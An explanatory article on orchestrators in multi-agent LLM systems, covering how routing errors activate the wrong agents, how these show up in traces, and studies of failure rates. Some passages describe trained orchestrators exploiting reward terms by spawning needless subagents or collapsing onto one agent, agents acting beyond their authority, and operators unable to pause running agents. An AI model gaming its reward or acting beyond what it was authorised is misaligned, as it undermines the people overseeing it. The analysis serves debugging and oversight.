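# Orchestrator failures that activate the wrong AI agents, and prompting as a control

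## How an orchestrator decides which agent acts

An orchestrator is the component of a multi-agent AI system that decides which agent acts next and with what input. A multi-agent system divides one job among several AI agents, and developers use this design for customer support, research and data analysis. The division only helps if each piece of work reaches the agent the designer intended. When a customer support orchestrator gets this wrong, the wrong agent may answer the customer, or act on the customer's account if it has access, while the right agent does nothing.

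Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", which is the sense used here. A language model only produces text. A tool is a function, such as one that looks up an order or issues a refund, that ordinary software runs when the model writes a request for it in an agreed format. The software gives the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another request. Each agent also has a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation or task begins. Two agents can therefore run on the same model and differ only in their prompts and tools. *Orchestral AI* (2026), a paper about a framework for building agents, gives the example of a code-reviewing agent with tools for checking code and a data-analysis agent with tools for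 plotting. A specialist agent is an agent like these, with one area of work, that the orchestrator can call on.

The orchestrator may be a model, ordinary code, or both. *InconLens* (2026) describes an ambitious version that breaks the user's request into intermediate goals, assigns subtasks to specialist agents, monitors their progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop. A few lines of code that give each agent a turn in rotation also count as an orchestrator. Both route requests, meaning they choose which agent receives each one. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) treats routing as one operation within orchestration, which also covers how the agents connect and how information flows between them.

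In a handoff, one agent passes control of the task to another. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a guide to the company's software for building agents, explains that the software presents each possible handoff to the model as a tool. For example, when the model writes a request for the tool `transfer_to_refund_agent`, the software makes the refund agent active. The routing decision in such a system is therefore a short piece of text that the model generates, open to the same influences as its other output.

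A trace is the recorded sequence of messages, choices and actions in one run. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) writes it as a list with one entry per step, giving the active agent, its action and the state of the task. Somebody usually has to assemble this list because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the information is scattered across the contexts of different agents (a context is the text available to a model when it writes). When users complained that Anthropic's agents were "not finding obvious information", the company's engineers could not tell whether bad search queries, poor sources or failing tools were to blame until they added tracing.

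### One request, four decisions

A hypothetical support system has four specialist agents, which handle billing, refunds, technical problems and account closures. A customer writes, "I was charged twice; fix it or I'll close my account." The designer intends only the billing agent to act, because it can check the charges and correct a duplicate. But the message also contains wording that matches the other agents' jobs. The double charge suggests a refund, "fix it" sounds like a technical fault, and "I'll close my account" mentions account closure, although the customer is only threatening to leave.

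The right agent for a message depends on how the designer has divided the work, so it can't be determined from the message alone. OpenAI's guide illustrates its handoffs with a triage agent, which receives each request and passes it on, sending a case to a refund agent with the reason "duplicate_charge". Another designer could reasonably have divided the work differently.

Before any agent answers this customer, the system has to settle four things.

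The eligible set contains the agents that the software lets the orchestrator activate at a given step. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the map of permitted delegations and handoffs the "control graph" and distinguishes it from the rule that picks among them. In OpenAI's software, a developer can attach a condition to a handoff so that the model receives the handoff tool only in runs that meet the condition. For example, the support system could offer the closure handoff only when the customer has opened the account settings page.

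Developers can also make agents eligible to act without noticing. Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) describes the .NET and Python versions of the company's Agent Framework. The .NET version allows only the handoffs that the developer declares, while the Python version lets every agent hand off to every other if the developer declares none. If the support system were built with the Python default, its other agents could hand off to the closure agent from the customer's first message, even though nobody had decided to allow it.

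Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat*, part of the documentation for its AutoGen framework, shows how a model selects one of the eligible agents. The software gives the model a prompt containing each candidate's name and description, the conversation so far and an instruction to select one agent for the next task. The model returns a name. In this design, the model uses a short description of each candidate and does not need the candidate's own instructions. If the closure agent's description reads "Handles customers who want to close their account", it shares more words with the customer's message than "Handles invoices and payments" does. A capable model will probably not choose on shared words alone, but the description and the message are most of the information it has.

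Handoff systems rely on the same short texts. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, a handoff tool's description defaults to the receiving agent's description, or to that agent's name if it has no description.

An orchestrator can select the next agent without using a model. AG2's *GroupChat*, a guide to another open-source framework, lists rotation, random choice and manual selection by a human alongside selection by a model, and developers can also supply their own function. AG2's *Customized GroupChat flows*, which documents an older version now in maintenance mode, gives an example in which a human administrator reviews a plan. The function passes the turn from the administrator to the engineer agent only if the administrator's message contains the word "Approve", so the same message always produces the same choice. In AutoGen, the developer's function can also decide some cases and leave the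 rest to the model.

Choosing which agent speaks next is a separate operation from sending text to agents. In the group chat that Microsoft documents for its Agent Framework, the orchestrator broadcasts each response to all the other agents so that they have the latest history, then picks the next speaker and sends a request to that agent alone. The closure agent therefore has the customer's threat in its context but has received no request to act on it.

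The selected agent may receive the whole conversation or very little of it. An OpenAI handoff passes on the entire conversation unless the developer adds a filter. *Agents that Matter* (2026) tested a centralised design, in which worker agents saw only the lead agent's coordination messages, and a hybrid design, in which they also saw one another's findings between rounds. A lead agent in the support system might write to billing, "Customer reports a duplicate charge; check and correct it." That message leaves out the misleading mention of closing the account, but it also leaves out the fact that the customer is about to leave, which might have been relevant to the billing agent's answer.

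An agent that receives a request can answer it, use a tool or pass it to another agent. According to Microsoft's handoff documentation, a developer cannot force an agent to hand off every time by requiring a tool call, because the agent would then be unable to give meaningful responses. A triage agent may therefore answer the customer itself even if it has been instructed always to route requests.

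A prompt can also ask an agent to decline to respond. AG2's older guide includes a counting game among nine agents, in which each message may carry a tag naming the next speaker. Every agent's system prompt tells it not to respond as the named speaker if the tag does not name it, and to suggest a relevant team leader instead. This adds a second check, in which the selected agent can catch a selection mistake, though only the prompt enforces it. If a developer sets up a conversation so that every message prompts every agent, this is the only check left.

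### Central control, handoffs and shared conversations

Systems differ in who makes these decisions, and developers mostly choose among three arrangements.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes specialist agents under a central orchestrator as "non-proactive", meaning they run only when the orchestrator assigns them a subtask. The orchestrator typically writes a plan first, often a graph whose nodes are subtasks and whose edges fix their order, and then the system executes it. Other designs plan during execution. In the "magentic" pattern described in Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), a manager agent assigns work, checks progress after each round and revises the plan if the team stalls. The developer limits the number of rounds and resets.

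A central orchestrator can call a specialist the way it calls any other tool and get the result back. In *Orchestral AI*, the specialist cannot tell whether another agent or a human has invoked it. An account-closure agent in that position could recognize a mistaken call only from the content of the request. The lead agent in *Agents that Matter* had no tools for acting on its environment, but this offers limited protection because a lead agent that cannot close an account can still call an agent that can.

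Where agents hand off to each other, there is no central authority. The active agent decides whether to answer or pass the task on, and the agent that receives it takes over completely. Microsoft describes the split of responsibility this way: "Routing decisions stay with the agents; topology and guardrails stay with the developer." OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises developers to choose between handoffs and the central arrangement by asking who should own the final answer to the user.

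An agent can also keep control between messages. In Microsoft's .NET version, each new customer message returns to the triage agent unless the developer turns on a setting that sends it to the last specialist to respond. The Python version sends it to the last specialist by default. This helps when a customer has a follow-up question for billing. But if the closure agent has taken over by mistake, the customer's correction, "No, I just want the second charge removed", also goes to the closure agent, which has to recognise the error and hand the case back.

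In a group conversation, all agents contribute to a single thread. A manager selects a speaker, receives its message, and broadcasts it to the other agents. This form of routing is called speaker selection. The manager is still a central component, so group conversation differs from central control mainly in what the agents read. A centrally controlled specialist may see only one subtask, while a member of a group chat sees the whole discussion.

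In Microsoft's framework, handoff rules govern only which agent can take over next. All participants in a handoff workflow still receive the user's messages and each other's responses. A designer who wants to keep the customer's words from the closure agent therefore has to restrict which messages it receives, as well as whether it can take over.

### Unintended and missed activation

The terms can now be exact. Take a step to be one round of routing: a message comes in, and the agents it activates respond or take an action. At step *t*, let A be the authorised set, the agents that the designer intends to act, and let R be the set of agents that do act. Then:

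- R − A, the agents that acted without authorisation, is the unintended activation at that step.
- A − R, the authorised agents that did not act, is the missed activation.

Reading a message does not put an agent in R. Counting specialists only, the customer's message gives A = {billing}, and the outcomes include these:

| What happens | R | R − A | A − R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing checks the charge | {billing} | none | none |
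| Billing checks the charge and the refund agent also pays the customer | {billing, refund} | {refund} | none |
| The closure agent alone replies | {closure} | {closure} | {billing} |
| Nobody responds | none | none | {billing} |

If a system activates exactly one agent per step and the designer authorises exactly one, every wrong choice produces both faults, as when the closure agent replies in place of billing. When several agents can act in the same step, either fault can occur without the other. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* assigns one active agent to each step, which is enough for many systems. But Anthropic's lead agent starts three to five subagents in parallel, and for a system like that R has to be a set.

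As long as the software enforces eligibility correctly, R lies inside the eligible set, E, so unintended activation can only come from agents that are eligible but not authorised, the set E − A. When all four specialists are eligible, three could be activated wrongly. Making the closure agent ineligible reduces that to two.

The authorised set can change from step to step. Suppose the designer wants billing to confirm the duplicate before the refund agent pays the money back. Then A = {billing} at step 1 and A = {refund} at step 2, so a payment by the refund agent is an unintended activation at step 1 but correct at step 2. Someone reading a trace can see which agent paid and when, but can't tell whether the payment was a fault unless the designer has written down which agent was supposed to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* draws a related distinction between finding the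 agent that caused an outcome and who authorised its action.

The definition counts both replies and actions, but their consequences differ. If the closure agent writes "I'm sorry you're leaving us", the customer is annoyed, but billing can still correct the mistake. The message does stay in the shared history, where it may influence which agent is selected next. If the agent closes the account, a later message can't undo that. Developers can require human approval before a tool runs, which Microsoft's handoff guide recommends for refunds, purchases and irreversible actions.

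Actions can also be harder for the other agents to notice. The same framework shares messages among the agents but not their tool calls. If a refund agent pays the customer without mentioning it, the billing agent's copy of the conversation won't show the refund, and the billing agent may correct the charge a second time.

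## How an agent that was not meant to act gets activated

Suppose the closure agent writes "I'm sorry you're leaving us" to the customer with the double charge. The selector may have picked it because the message mentioned closing an account. Or the selector may have written something the software couldn't read, and the software defaulted to the closure agent. Or the closure agent may have been handling the conversation since an earlier message, so it wasn't selected for this one. The customer sees the same reply in each case, but a better agent description would help only if the selector made the choice.

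Finding the cause of a wrong activation means tracing the system's decisions about which agents were eligible, which one to select, which messages each agent received, which agent controlled the conversation and when to stop. Software manuals and bug reports are good sources on how these decisions go wrong, but they don't show how often it happens.

### Agents that become eligible by accident

Microsoft's Python handoff lets every agent hand off to every other by default. In an AG2 group chat, any agent can likewise follow any other unless the developer supplies a table of allowed or disallowed transitions. The only unusual thing in the trace is a candidate list that is longer than the designer intended.

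Software can also apply a developer's rule too widely. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that works through chat applications such as Discord and Slack, uses "bindings" to assign agents to conversations. A code fix, *fix(routing): exclude peer-specific bindings from guild-wide matching*, stopped bindings meant for one person's chat from also matching unrelated group channels. If the support company had bound the closure agent to a private chat with one manager, a fault like this could have made the agent answer in the channel where customers write. The closure agent would then appear in the trace with no selector call before it, because a fixed rule activated it.

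An agent's message can also change which agents are eligible to speak next. With AG2's default settings, when a message proposes a function call, the software chooses the next speaker from the agents that have that function, which makes sense because the others couldn't run it. But suppose the billing agent's model has information about a `close_account` function and, taking the customer's threat literally, proposes calling it. If only the closure agent has that function, it will be the only agent the software can choose. This cause can be identified by the function's name in the message just before the closure agent's turn.

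### Overlapping descriptions and misleading words

Agent descriptions can be clear individually and still overlap, even when they follow Microsoft's recommendation to use "meaningful names and descriptions". For example, "Handles payment problems" is accurate for a billing agent and "Handles customers who are owed money" is accurate for a refunds agent, but a double charge fits both. If the designer wants billing to confirm the duplicate first and neither description includes that rule, the model could pick either agent.

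A wrong guess looks normal in the trace because the selector returns one valid name at the first attempt and the software raises no error. The overlap between the agents' jobs only shows when someone compares runs and finds that nearly identical complaints went to billing in some and to refunds in others. The refund agent might then pay the customer before anyone has checked that the second charge was a duplicate. Automatic checks are not much help. AG2 raises an error if two agents in a group chat have the same name, but it accepts agents called `billing` and `payments` even if their jobs are identical.

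A selector can also choose the wrong agent when the agents' descriptions don't overlap, because a phrase in the message can superficially match the wrong description. For example, a billing complaint that includes the threat "I'll close my account" could go to the closure agent, which might then send a cancellation form or, if it has the tool, close the account. The selector may also choose that agent when a customer writes "please don't close my account". If the complaint goes to the billing agent once the threat is removed, the phrase was probably the cause.

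The selector's own instructions may make this more likely. Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams* prints AutoGen's default selector prompt, which begins "You are in a role play game" and instructs the model to read the conversation and select the next role to play. AG2 uses nearly the same wording. A model that took this literally would predict who is likely to speak next rather than decide who should do the work. If a customer in the role play threatened to leave, the model could well select an account closure agent as the next speaker. This is an inference from the wording, not a measured effect.

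In *Analysing Next Speaker Prediction in Multi-Party Conversation Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Mori, Inoue and colleagues found a related bias in models predicting who would speak next in human conversations. The models named one participant too often, even when the conversation left open who would speak next. Giving them explicit turn-taking rules reduced the bias. The speakers were not specialist agents with descriptions, so the study doesn't show that a selector would favour the closure agent. But it suggests that when a message leaves the choice open, a selector's mistakes may activate one agent more often than the others.

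### When the software cannot read the selector's answer

Sometimes the selector model returns two names instead of one, or an explanation with no name, and the software has to handle that output.

AG2 asks the model again, up to two times by default. If the reply contained several names, the follow-up prompt gives rules for choosing one. The model should pick the agent in whose voice the text is written, then the agent the text calls "next", and otherwise the first agent named. Suppose the selector had written, "closure_agent could respond to the threat, but billing_agent can check the charge." This reply points fairly clearly to `billing_agent`. But it doesn't call either agent "next", so a model that applies the rules literally will return `closure_agent`.

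If the retries also fail, AG2 picks the next agent in the developer's list. If the technical agent spoke last and the closure agent is next in the list, the closure agent gets the turn, whatever the customer wrote. AutoGen makes three attempts by default, then uses the previous speaker or, if there isn't one, the first agent in the list. If a developer lists the agents alphabetically, starting with `account_closure`, the closure agent therefore becomes the default for any opening message that the selector fails to route.

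A larger model doesn't always solve the problem. In *SelectorGroupChat leveraging Ollama model does not select speaker*, a user of AutoGen 0.4.5 reported that speaker selection failed on examples from the documentation with three Llama models, the largest more than twenty times the size of the smallest. All three ran locally through a program called Ollama and failed in the same way, so the cause may have been in their shared setup.

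In a trace, the first sign is several selector calls in a row with no agent's turn between them. Developers can easily miss this in AG2, which doesn't print the selection exchange unless they turn on a setting. With the setting off, a turn that the closure agent got because of its place in a list looks like any other choice.

### A fallback that returns the excluded agent

By default, AutoGen's selector group chat tries not to let an agent speak twice in a row. The fallback returns exactly the agent that this rule excludes. The bug has the number 7471 in AutoGen's public list of issues, and extrasmall0, in *fix(agentchat): respect allow_repeated_speaker=False in selector fallback*, proposed a correction as pull request 7568. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers can accept or reject.)

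In the support system, the fault would work like this:

1. The closure agent replies to the customer, and the software records it as the previous speaker.
2. Because repeats are off, the software draws up a candidate list without the closure agent, leaving billing, refunds and technical.
3. The selector model receives this list but doesn't return a valid choice. It may name two agents, or name the closure agent again because the last message was about leaving.
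4. Two more attempts fail.
5. The fallback ignores the candidate list and returns the previous speaker, which is the closure agent.
6. The closure agent writes another message, and the software goes back to step 2.

The selector may well fail again, because its prompt contains the same candidates and customer message, plus one more message from the closure agent. Programmers call this a livelock, meaning that the system keeps working without making progress. Twenty rounds would produce 60 failed selector calls, and each round would give the closure agent another opportunity to use its tools.

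Microsoft's reference documents both of the behaviours that conflict here. The setting keeps the previous speaker off the candidate list, while the fallback uses the previous speaker. Each would be reasonable alone. The reference also says that the model may still select the previous speaker when repeats are off, with a warning in the log, so the setting was never a strict limit. The closure agent therefore remained in the eligible set, E, even though the candidate list left it out.

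The first visible sign is that the same agent speaks twice in a row even though repeats are off. The code that extrasmall0 quotes also logs a warning just before it returns the previous speaker, so a developer can tell this fault from a selector that chose the same agent twice.

The proposed correction picks an agent at random from the candidate list. This gets the system out of the loop, but if the list contains billing, refunds and technical, and only one of them is authorised, an even random choice would activate an unauthorised agent two times out of three. If a wrong agent could do real damage, it would be safer to stop and ask a person.

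The fallback may also select an agent that a developer has filtered out. AutoGen lets developers supply their own function to filter the candidates, and Microsoft describes the fallback without mentioning an exception for such filters. A developer who uses a filter to exclude the closure agent should check that a failed selection can't activate it.

The pull request was still open on 25 April 2026. VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* quotes Microsoft's assurance that AutoGen would continue to get bug fixes, but no new features. By August 2026, the introduction to AutoGen's code described it as community-managed. Anyone who still uses AutoGen should read the fallback code in their installed version.

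### Messages that reach every agent

An agent in a group chat can't address just one other agent because the chat broadcasts every message, according to a reply in *FSM/Speaker Transition Control in Autogen v0.4*, a discussion among AutoGen's users and developers. If the billing agent writes, "Refund agent, please pay back the second charge", the closure and technical agents receive that message too, and the refund agent does nothing until the selector picks it. In Microsoft's own example, a planning agent likewise assigns each task on a line that begins with another agent's name, but these lines are ordinary text, and the selector has to read them and choose accordingly.

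Delivering a message to several agents is harmless as long as only the selected agent is asked to respond. Unintended activations occur when software treats every delivery as a request, for example because a developer has connected several agents to one Slack channel and each runs whenever a new message appears. The customer's complaint then starts all four specialists. The billing agent checks the charge, the refunds agent pays it back, the technical agent asks for a screenshot and the closure agent says goodbye. The authorised agent has acted, so there are three unintended activations but no missed one.

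The trace shows several replies to the same message, close together in time, with no selector call before them. If the agents also respond to one another, each reply can activate the others again.

### A stale record of who holds the conversation

In Swarm, AutoGen's handoff system, the software changes its record of the active agent only when the current speaker sends a handoff message.

An agent can announce a transfer without making one. The closure agent might write, "I'll pass you to billing, who can remove the second charge", but its model never calls the handoff tool. The customer answers, "Thanks, it's the one from 3 May", and the software sends this reply to the closure agent. Someone reading only the messages would think billing had taken over, but the trace shows no handoff event after the promise.

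The software can also misidentify which agent has just spoken. Govaerdhanan (2025), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, described this problem in a reply to a developer whose group chat hung after an agent's turn. The group-chat manager in this framework identifies the speaker partly by the author name on the message. If a custom agent's message carries a different name from the one the manager selected, the history doesn't advance correctly. In the support system, the billing agent might answer under the name "Assistant", and the manager would keep waiting for a reply that had already arrived. The next authorised agent would never get its turn, which is a missed activation.

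A request left over from an earlier conversation can also activate the wrong agent. Microsoft explains that when an AutoGen team finishes a task, the team and all its agents keep the context for the next task unless the developer calls a reset function. Suppose the company uses one team for two customers and forgets the reset. The first customer asked to close an account, and the second complains about a double charge. The selector and the closure agent both still have the first customer's request in their context, so the closure agent might act on it during the second customer's conversation. Which account it closed would depend on how its tool identified the customer. The first sign of this failure is a new conversation that begins with messages already in its history.

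Restoring a saved conversation carries a similar risk. Microsoft warns that saving a team's state while the team is running may produce an inconsistent copy.

### Stop signals that do not stop the run

Once the last authorised agent has finished, any further activation is unintended, so the system has to detect that the work is done. In Microsoft's example, the planning agent writes "TERMINATE" when all the subtasks are complete, and a cap ends the conversation after 25 messages if it has not already ended. An AutoGen chat with no termination condition and no turn limit runs indefinitely. AG2 stops after ten rounds by default.

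Suppose the billing agent removes the second charge and writes, "All done, the duplicate is gone", but no agent writes the stop word. The software then chooses another speaker. AutoGen leaves the previous speaker off the list by default, so the remaining candidates are refunds, technical and closure. All three should stay out, so even a very capable selector can't choose well. The refund agent might pay back a charge that the billing agent has already removed. The trace would show this failure as an agent acting after another agent has reported that the work is finished.

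Stop words can also end a run too early. *Testing AutoGen GroupChat*, a blog post by the testing-tool vendor HelpMeTest, advises developers to test for messages that happen to contain the stop word. If the software checks customers' messages as well as the agents', a customer who writes "TERMINATE MY ACCOUNT" could end the run before any agent has acted.

HelpMeTest also argues that a group chat that consistently reaches its round limit has a broken termination condition. This rule of thumb is useful because the limit hides the fault. The run ends and the customer gets an answer, but several agents may have taken unnecessary turns.

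A human operator who sees the closure agent running may not be able to stop it by pausing the team. AutoGen's pause function, which Microsoft labels experimental, calls a method on each agent that does nothing by default, so the closure agent keeps running unless a developer has written a pause method for it. Cancelling the run is more forceful, but Microsoft warns that it can leave the team in an inconsistent state and may not reset the termination condition.

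### More agents than the task needs

A central orchestrator can activate the wrong agents by dividing a task too finely. It might split the customer's complaint into four jobs: check the charges, issue a refund, look for a technical fault that caused the double charge, and prepare to close the account. Each specialist then follows its brief. The closure agent has little reason to doubt the request because, unlike in a group chat, it sees "Prepare to close this customer's account" and not the customer's own words.

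The trace contains an explicit delegation for each agent, which distinguishes this fault from a broadcast. The first sign to look for is a delegation that doesn't match anything the customer asked for. Another sign, visible only at the end, is a result the orchestrator never uses in its answer.

Anthropic's research system started surplus subagents during development, and training can also encourage this. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys attempts to train orchestrators by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that choices that led to higher reward become more likely. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used this method for its Kimi K2.5 model, which can start up to 100 subagents. One part of the reward encouraged working in parallel, because an orchestrator may otherwise learn to do everything alone. This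 gave the orchestrator an incentive to start agents for no good reason, which Zhang calls "spurious parallelism", so Moonshot added another part to counteract it. Both parts were gradually reduced to zero during training.

It is hard to train an orchestrator out of this habit because the reward depends only on what happened. If the orchestrator calls the closure agent and the customer ends up satisfied, the score doesn't show whether the customer would have been just as satisfied without that call, because there was no run without it to compare. The work that Zhang collected up to May 2026 also included no method that explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to finish. The systems relied on an outside check or a fixed limit on steps.

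### Trained orchestrators that send nearly everything to one agent

Zhang also describes "one-dominant-agent collapse", in which the orchestrator sends nearly every task to a single agent that is slightly better than average. This can happen when all the agents share one reward.

An invented example shows why a small advantage could be enough. Say that a task succeeds 72% of the time with billing and 70% of the time with any other agent, averaged over all requests, and that the orchestrator sends a task to billing with probability *p*. If it pays no attention to the content of the request, the expected success rate is

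0.72*p* + 0.70(1 − *p*) = 0.70 + 0.02*p*

which is highest when *p* = 1. So an orchestrator that learns only from these averages does best by sending everything to billing. It could do better still by reading the requests, since the closure agent is presumably the best at closing accounts. But as *p* rises, the closure agent gets fewer requests, and the training process sees fewer of the successes that would correct the mistake.

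The customer with the double charge wouldn't notice anything wrong, because billing was the right agent. But the next customer, who wants to close an account, would reach billing too. A single trace isn't enough to establish the pattern, so someone has to count which agents act over many requests of different kinds.

Zhang cites no measurements or specific cases of this collapse, so it is a plausible risk rather than an established tendency. The survey found no general fix, although systems in which agents debate one another partly avoid the problem by rewarding diversity. Zhang also warns of the opposite outcome, "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator stops starting subagents once the reward for parallel work fades.

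Changing the team after training adds further uncertainty. Moonshot's later K2.6 model runs with up to 300 subagents, three times the number reported for K2.5, and Zhang notes that researchers have done little work on whether learned routing carries over to teams of a different size. A company that added a closure agent to a team whose orchestrator was trained without one would have to test for itself whether the routing still worked.

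### First signs of each fault

Most of these faults leave signs in a single trace, but someone has to compare several traces to notice overlapping agent descriptions or routing that has collapsed onto one agent.

| Fault | First visible sign |
|---|---|
| A routing rule matches too widely | An agent acts in the wrong channel, with no selector call before it |
| A proposed function call narrows the candidates | The message before the agent's turn contains the name of a function that only this agent has |
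| Agent descriptions overlap | Nearly identical requests go to different agents in different runs |
| A surface word misleads the selector | The selected agent's description repeats a phrase that isn't what the customer is asking for |
| The software can't read the selector's answer | Several selector calls occur in a row with no agent's turn between them |
| AutoGen's fallback returns the excluded agent | The same agent speaks twice in a row although repeats are off, after a warning in the log |
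| A broadcast acts as a request | Several agents reply to the same message almost at once |
| An agent announces a handoff but doesn't make it | A message promises a transfer and no handoff event follows |
| The manager doesn't recognise the speaker | The run hangs after a reply whose author name differs from the selected agent's |
| An earlier conversation remains in memory | The history isn't empty when a new conversation begins |
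| Nothing acts on the stop signal | An agent acts after another has reported that the work is finished |
| The orchestrator starts too many agents | A delegation doesn't correspond to anything in the request |
| A trained orchestrator collapses onto one agent | One agent receives nearly all requests, whatever they are about |

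## How often the orchestrator is at fault, and how studies tell

Estimates of the orchestrator's share of failures in multi-agent systems range from 18% to 79%. The studies behind these figures counted bug reports, faults in recorded runs, or failed runs that they attributed to the orchestrator. None counted unintended activations specifically, and an orchestrator can ruin a run without activating the wrong agent. For example, it could correctly send the double-charge complaint to the billing agent but then ignore the agent's answer, so the customer gets no help.

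### What developers complain about

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examines problems that developers reported on GitHub. The researchers collected 22,848 closed reports from 21 projects, including AutoGen, AG2 and OpenAI's agent software. They used a language model to narrow these to 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent systems, and a manual review left 944. The first author labelled each report with a short description and grouped similar labels into types and categories, which the other authors then checked.

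The largest category, "orchestration and execution", accounts for 22.0% of the 944 reports. One of its ten types is the "agent selection issue", in which the system fails to identify the right specialist or to give it the task. The two most frequent types are problems with coordination and handoffs (62 reports) and errors in the order of execution (40), so agent selection accounts for at most 40 reports, about 4% of the total.

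Even that ceiling combines missed activations with unintended ones. The study's example of an agent selection issue is a missed activation: a CrewAI user wrote that the manager model "does not seem to delegate the query to other agents". A complaint that an AutoGen group chat "keeps calling all the available agents" is much closer to unintended activation, but the study classifies it as an inefficiency, under performance problems. Counting unintended activations would therefore require rereading the reports.

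The category boundaries are also loose. The paper's introduction uses a CrewAI report about a manager agent that sent data in the wrong format as an example of an orchestration issue, but the paper later uses the same report as an example of a tool issue. It is also unclear how well the selected reports represent the rest. Two of the researchers found that 102 reports in a random sample of 500, about 20%, concerned multi-agent systems, whereas the full selection procedure kept only 4%. Either the filter missed many relevant reports or the later reading was stricter, and the shares could be different in the excluded reports.

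Bug reports are a poor guide to how often a fault happens. A report counts once whether the fault affected one user or thousands. When a selector returns a valid but wrong agent name, it raises no error, so people are less likely to report it than a crash.

### Faults found in recorded runs

Researchers who read traces can find faults that nobody reported. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues had six experts examine about 150 traces from five systems and drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure, known as MAST. Three experts independently labelled the same traces and revised the definitions where they disagreed, eventually reaching a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems. Its kappa against the human experts was 0.77.

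One of the 14 kinds of failure is "disobey role specification", which sounds close to unintended activation. Its frequency is 1.5% in the October 2025 revision. The 14 percentages add up to 100, so this is apparently 1.5% of all failure labels and doesn't directly measure the share of runs affected. The percentages have changed between versions. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still gives 41.77% for the category that includes role disobedience, while the October revision's figures put it at about 44%.

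An agent can disobey its role even when it was the right agent to activate. ChatDev, one of the systems in the study, imitates a software company whose staff are agents. In one example, the chief product officer ends a conversation without the chief executive's agreement. The product officer belonged in the conversation but didn't have the authority to end it alone. Conversely, if the selector wrongly gives the turn to the closure agent and that agent writes a polite goodbye, the label for disobeying a role doesn't apply, because the agent has followed its role.

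None of MAST's 14 kinds of failure covers choosing the wrong agent. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a study of teams whose agents keep their information private, compares its own list of failures with MAST's. It finds no MAST counterpart for two of its discovery and delegation failures, "wording-driven discovery" and "undiscovered capability". So the 1.5% isn't evidence that unintended activation is rare. MAST's 12.4% for failing to recognise that a task is complete may be more relevant, because agents shouldn't act after that point. But this category would also include a single agent repeating its own work.

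Cemri and colleagues changed ChatDev so that the chief executive had the final say, and they report a 9.4% gain in task success with the same model. They describe the change once as an adjustment to the workflow and once as an improvement to the agents' role specifications, so it is unclear how much a better prompt would achieve without a change in who has the final say.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates, in which several agents answer the same question over multiple rounds and try to agree. They ran 7,300 tasks, of which 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and analysed the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round. Language models did most of the labelling. Three people each labelled a sample of 200 failed debates, and the automatic labels matched their agreed labels well, with an F1 score (which accounts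 for both missed and false labels) of 0.91 for broad categories.

A debate could receive several labels, so the percentages add up to far more than 100. Agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94.9% of the failed debates and reached agreement badly, for instance too early, in 83.4%. These figures are almost no help in measuring unintended activation, since every agent in a debate is supposed to contribute. The coordination and orchestration category is more relevant, but it covers how the debate was run as well as which agents took part.

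Comparing failed debates with successful ones is more useful here, because failed runs alone can't show which errors are more common in failures. Pitre and colleagues took 500 debates that ended with the right answer and had a model label the errors without knowing the outcome. The model found at least one error in 91.2% of these debates. Reasoning errors were equally common in successes and failures, at 35%, whereas coordination errors appeared in 14% of successes and 53% of failures.

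A sample of failed runs also can't count the wrong activations that did no harm. If the closure agent says goodbye and billing corrects the charge anyway, the run succeeds and is left out. A developer would still want to know about it, because the closure agent might close an account the next time it is wrongly activated.

### The orchestrator's share of the blame

Two 2026 studies attribute each failed run to a single component, but their results differ widely. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes an average of 67.7% of failures to the orchestrator. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes 18 to 29% to orchestrators and planners, depending on the system.

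Zhu and colleagues built four systems, for research reports, coding, web browsing and document retrieval, each with GPT-4o as the orchestrator. They ran them on seven sets of test tasks and classified the failures by hand, attributing errors in planning or routing to the orchestrator and errors in using tools to the specialist agents. The orchestrator's share of failures ranged from 63.8% in the browsing system to 79.0% in the retrieval system. The paper's account of this analysis omits the number of failures and any measure of agreement between annotators, so it is hard to judge how precise these shares are.

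Chen and colleagues collected 380 runs of three systems, and 220 of the runs failed. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that directs a fixed team. SWE-Agent is a single agent that edits software, and the researchers treated its functions, such as planning, as separate components that could be at fault. Experts attributed each failure to one component and one step. Around half of the failures came from components that interact with the outside world, such as those that browse the web or edit code.

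The choice of systems does not seem to explain the gap, because Magentic-One appears in both studies. Zhu and colleagues modelled their coding system on it. The orchestrator's share in that system must have been at least 63.8%, the lowest in their study, compared with no more than 29% in the other study. The two versions may have run on different models and tasks, so some of the difference could come from the set-up.

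The results depend on the model and can change with its settings. All the orchestrator failures in the 67.7% figure come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and may not carry over to newer models. In the same paper, the researchers reduced the amount of reasoning that GPT-5 did before each decision, and its rate of successful steps as an orchestrator rose from 25.1% to 30.2%. They suggest that the model's long reasoning had crowded out its instructions and the specialists' messages.

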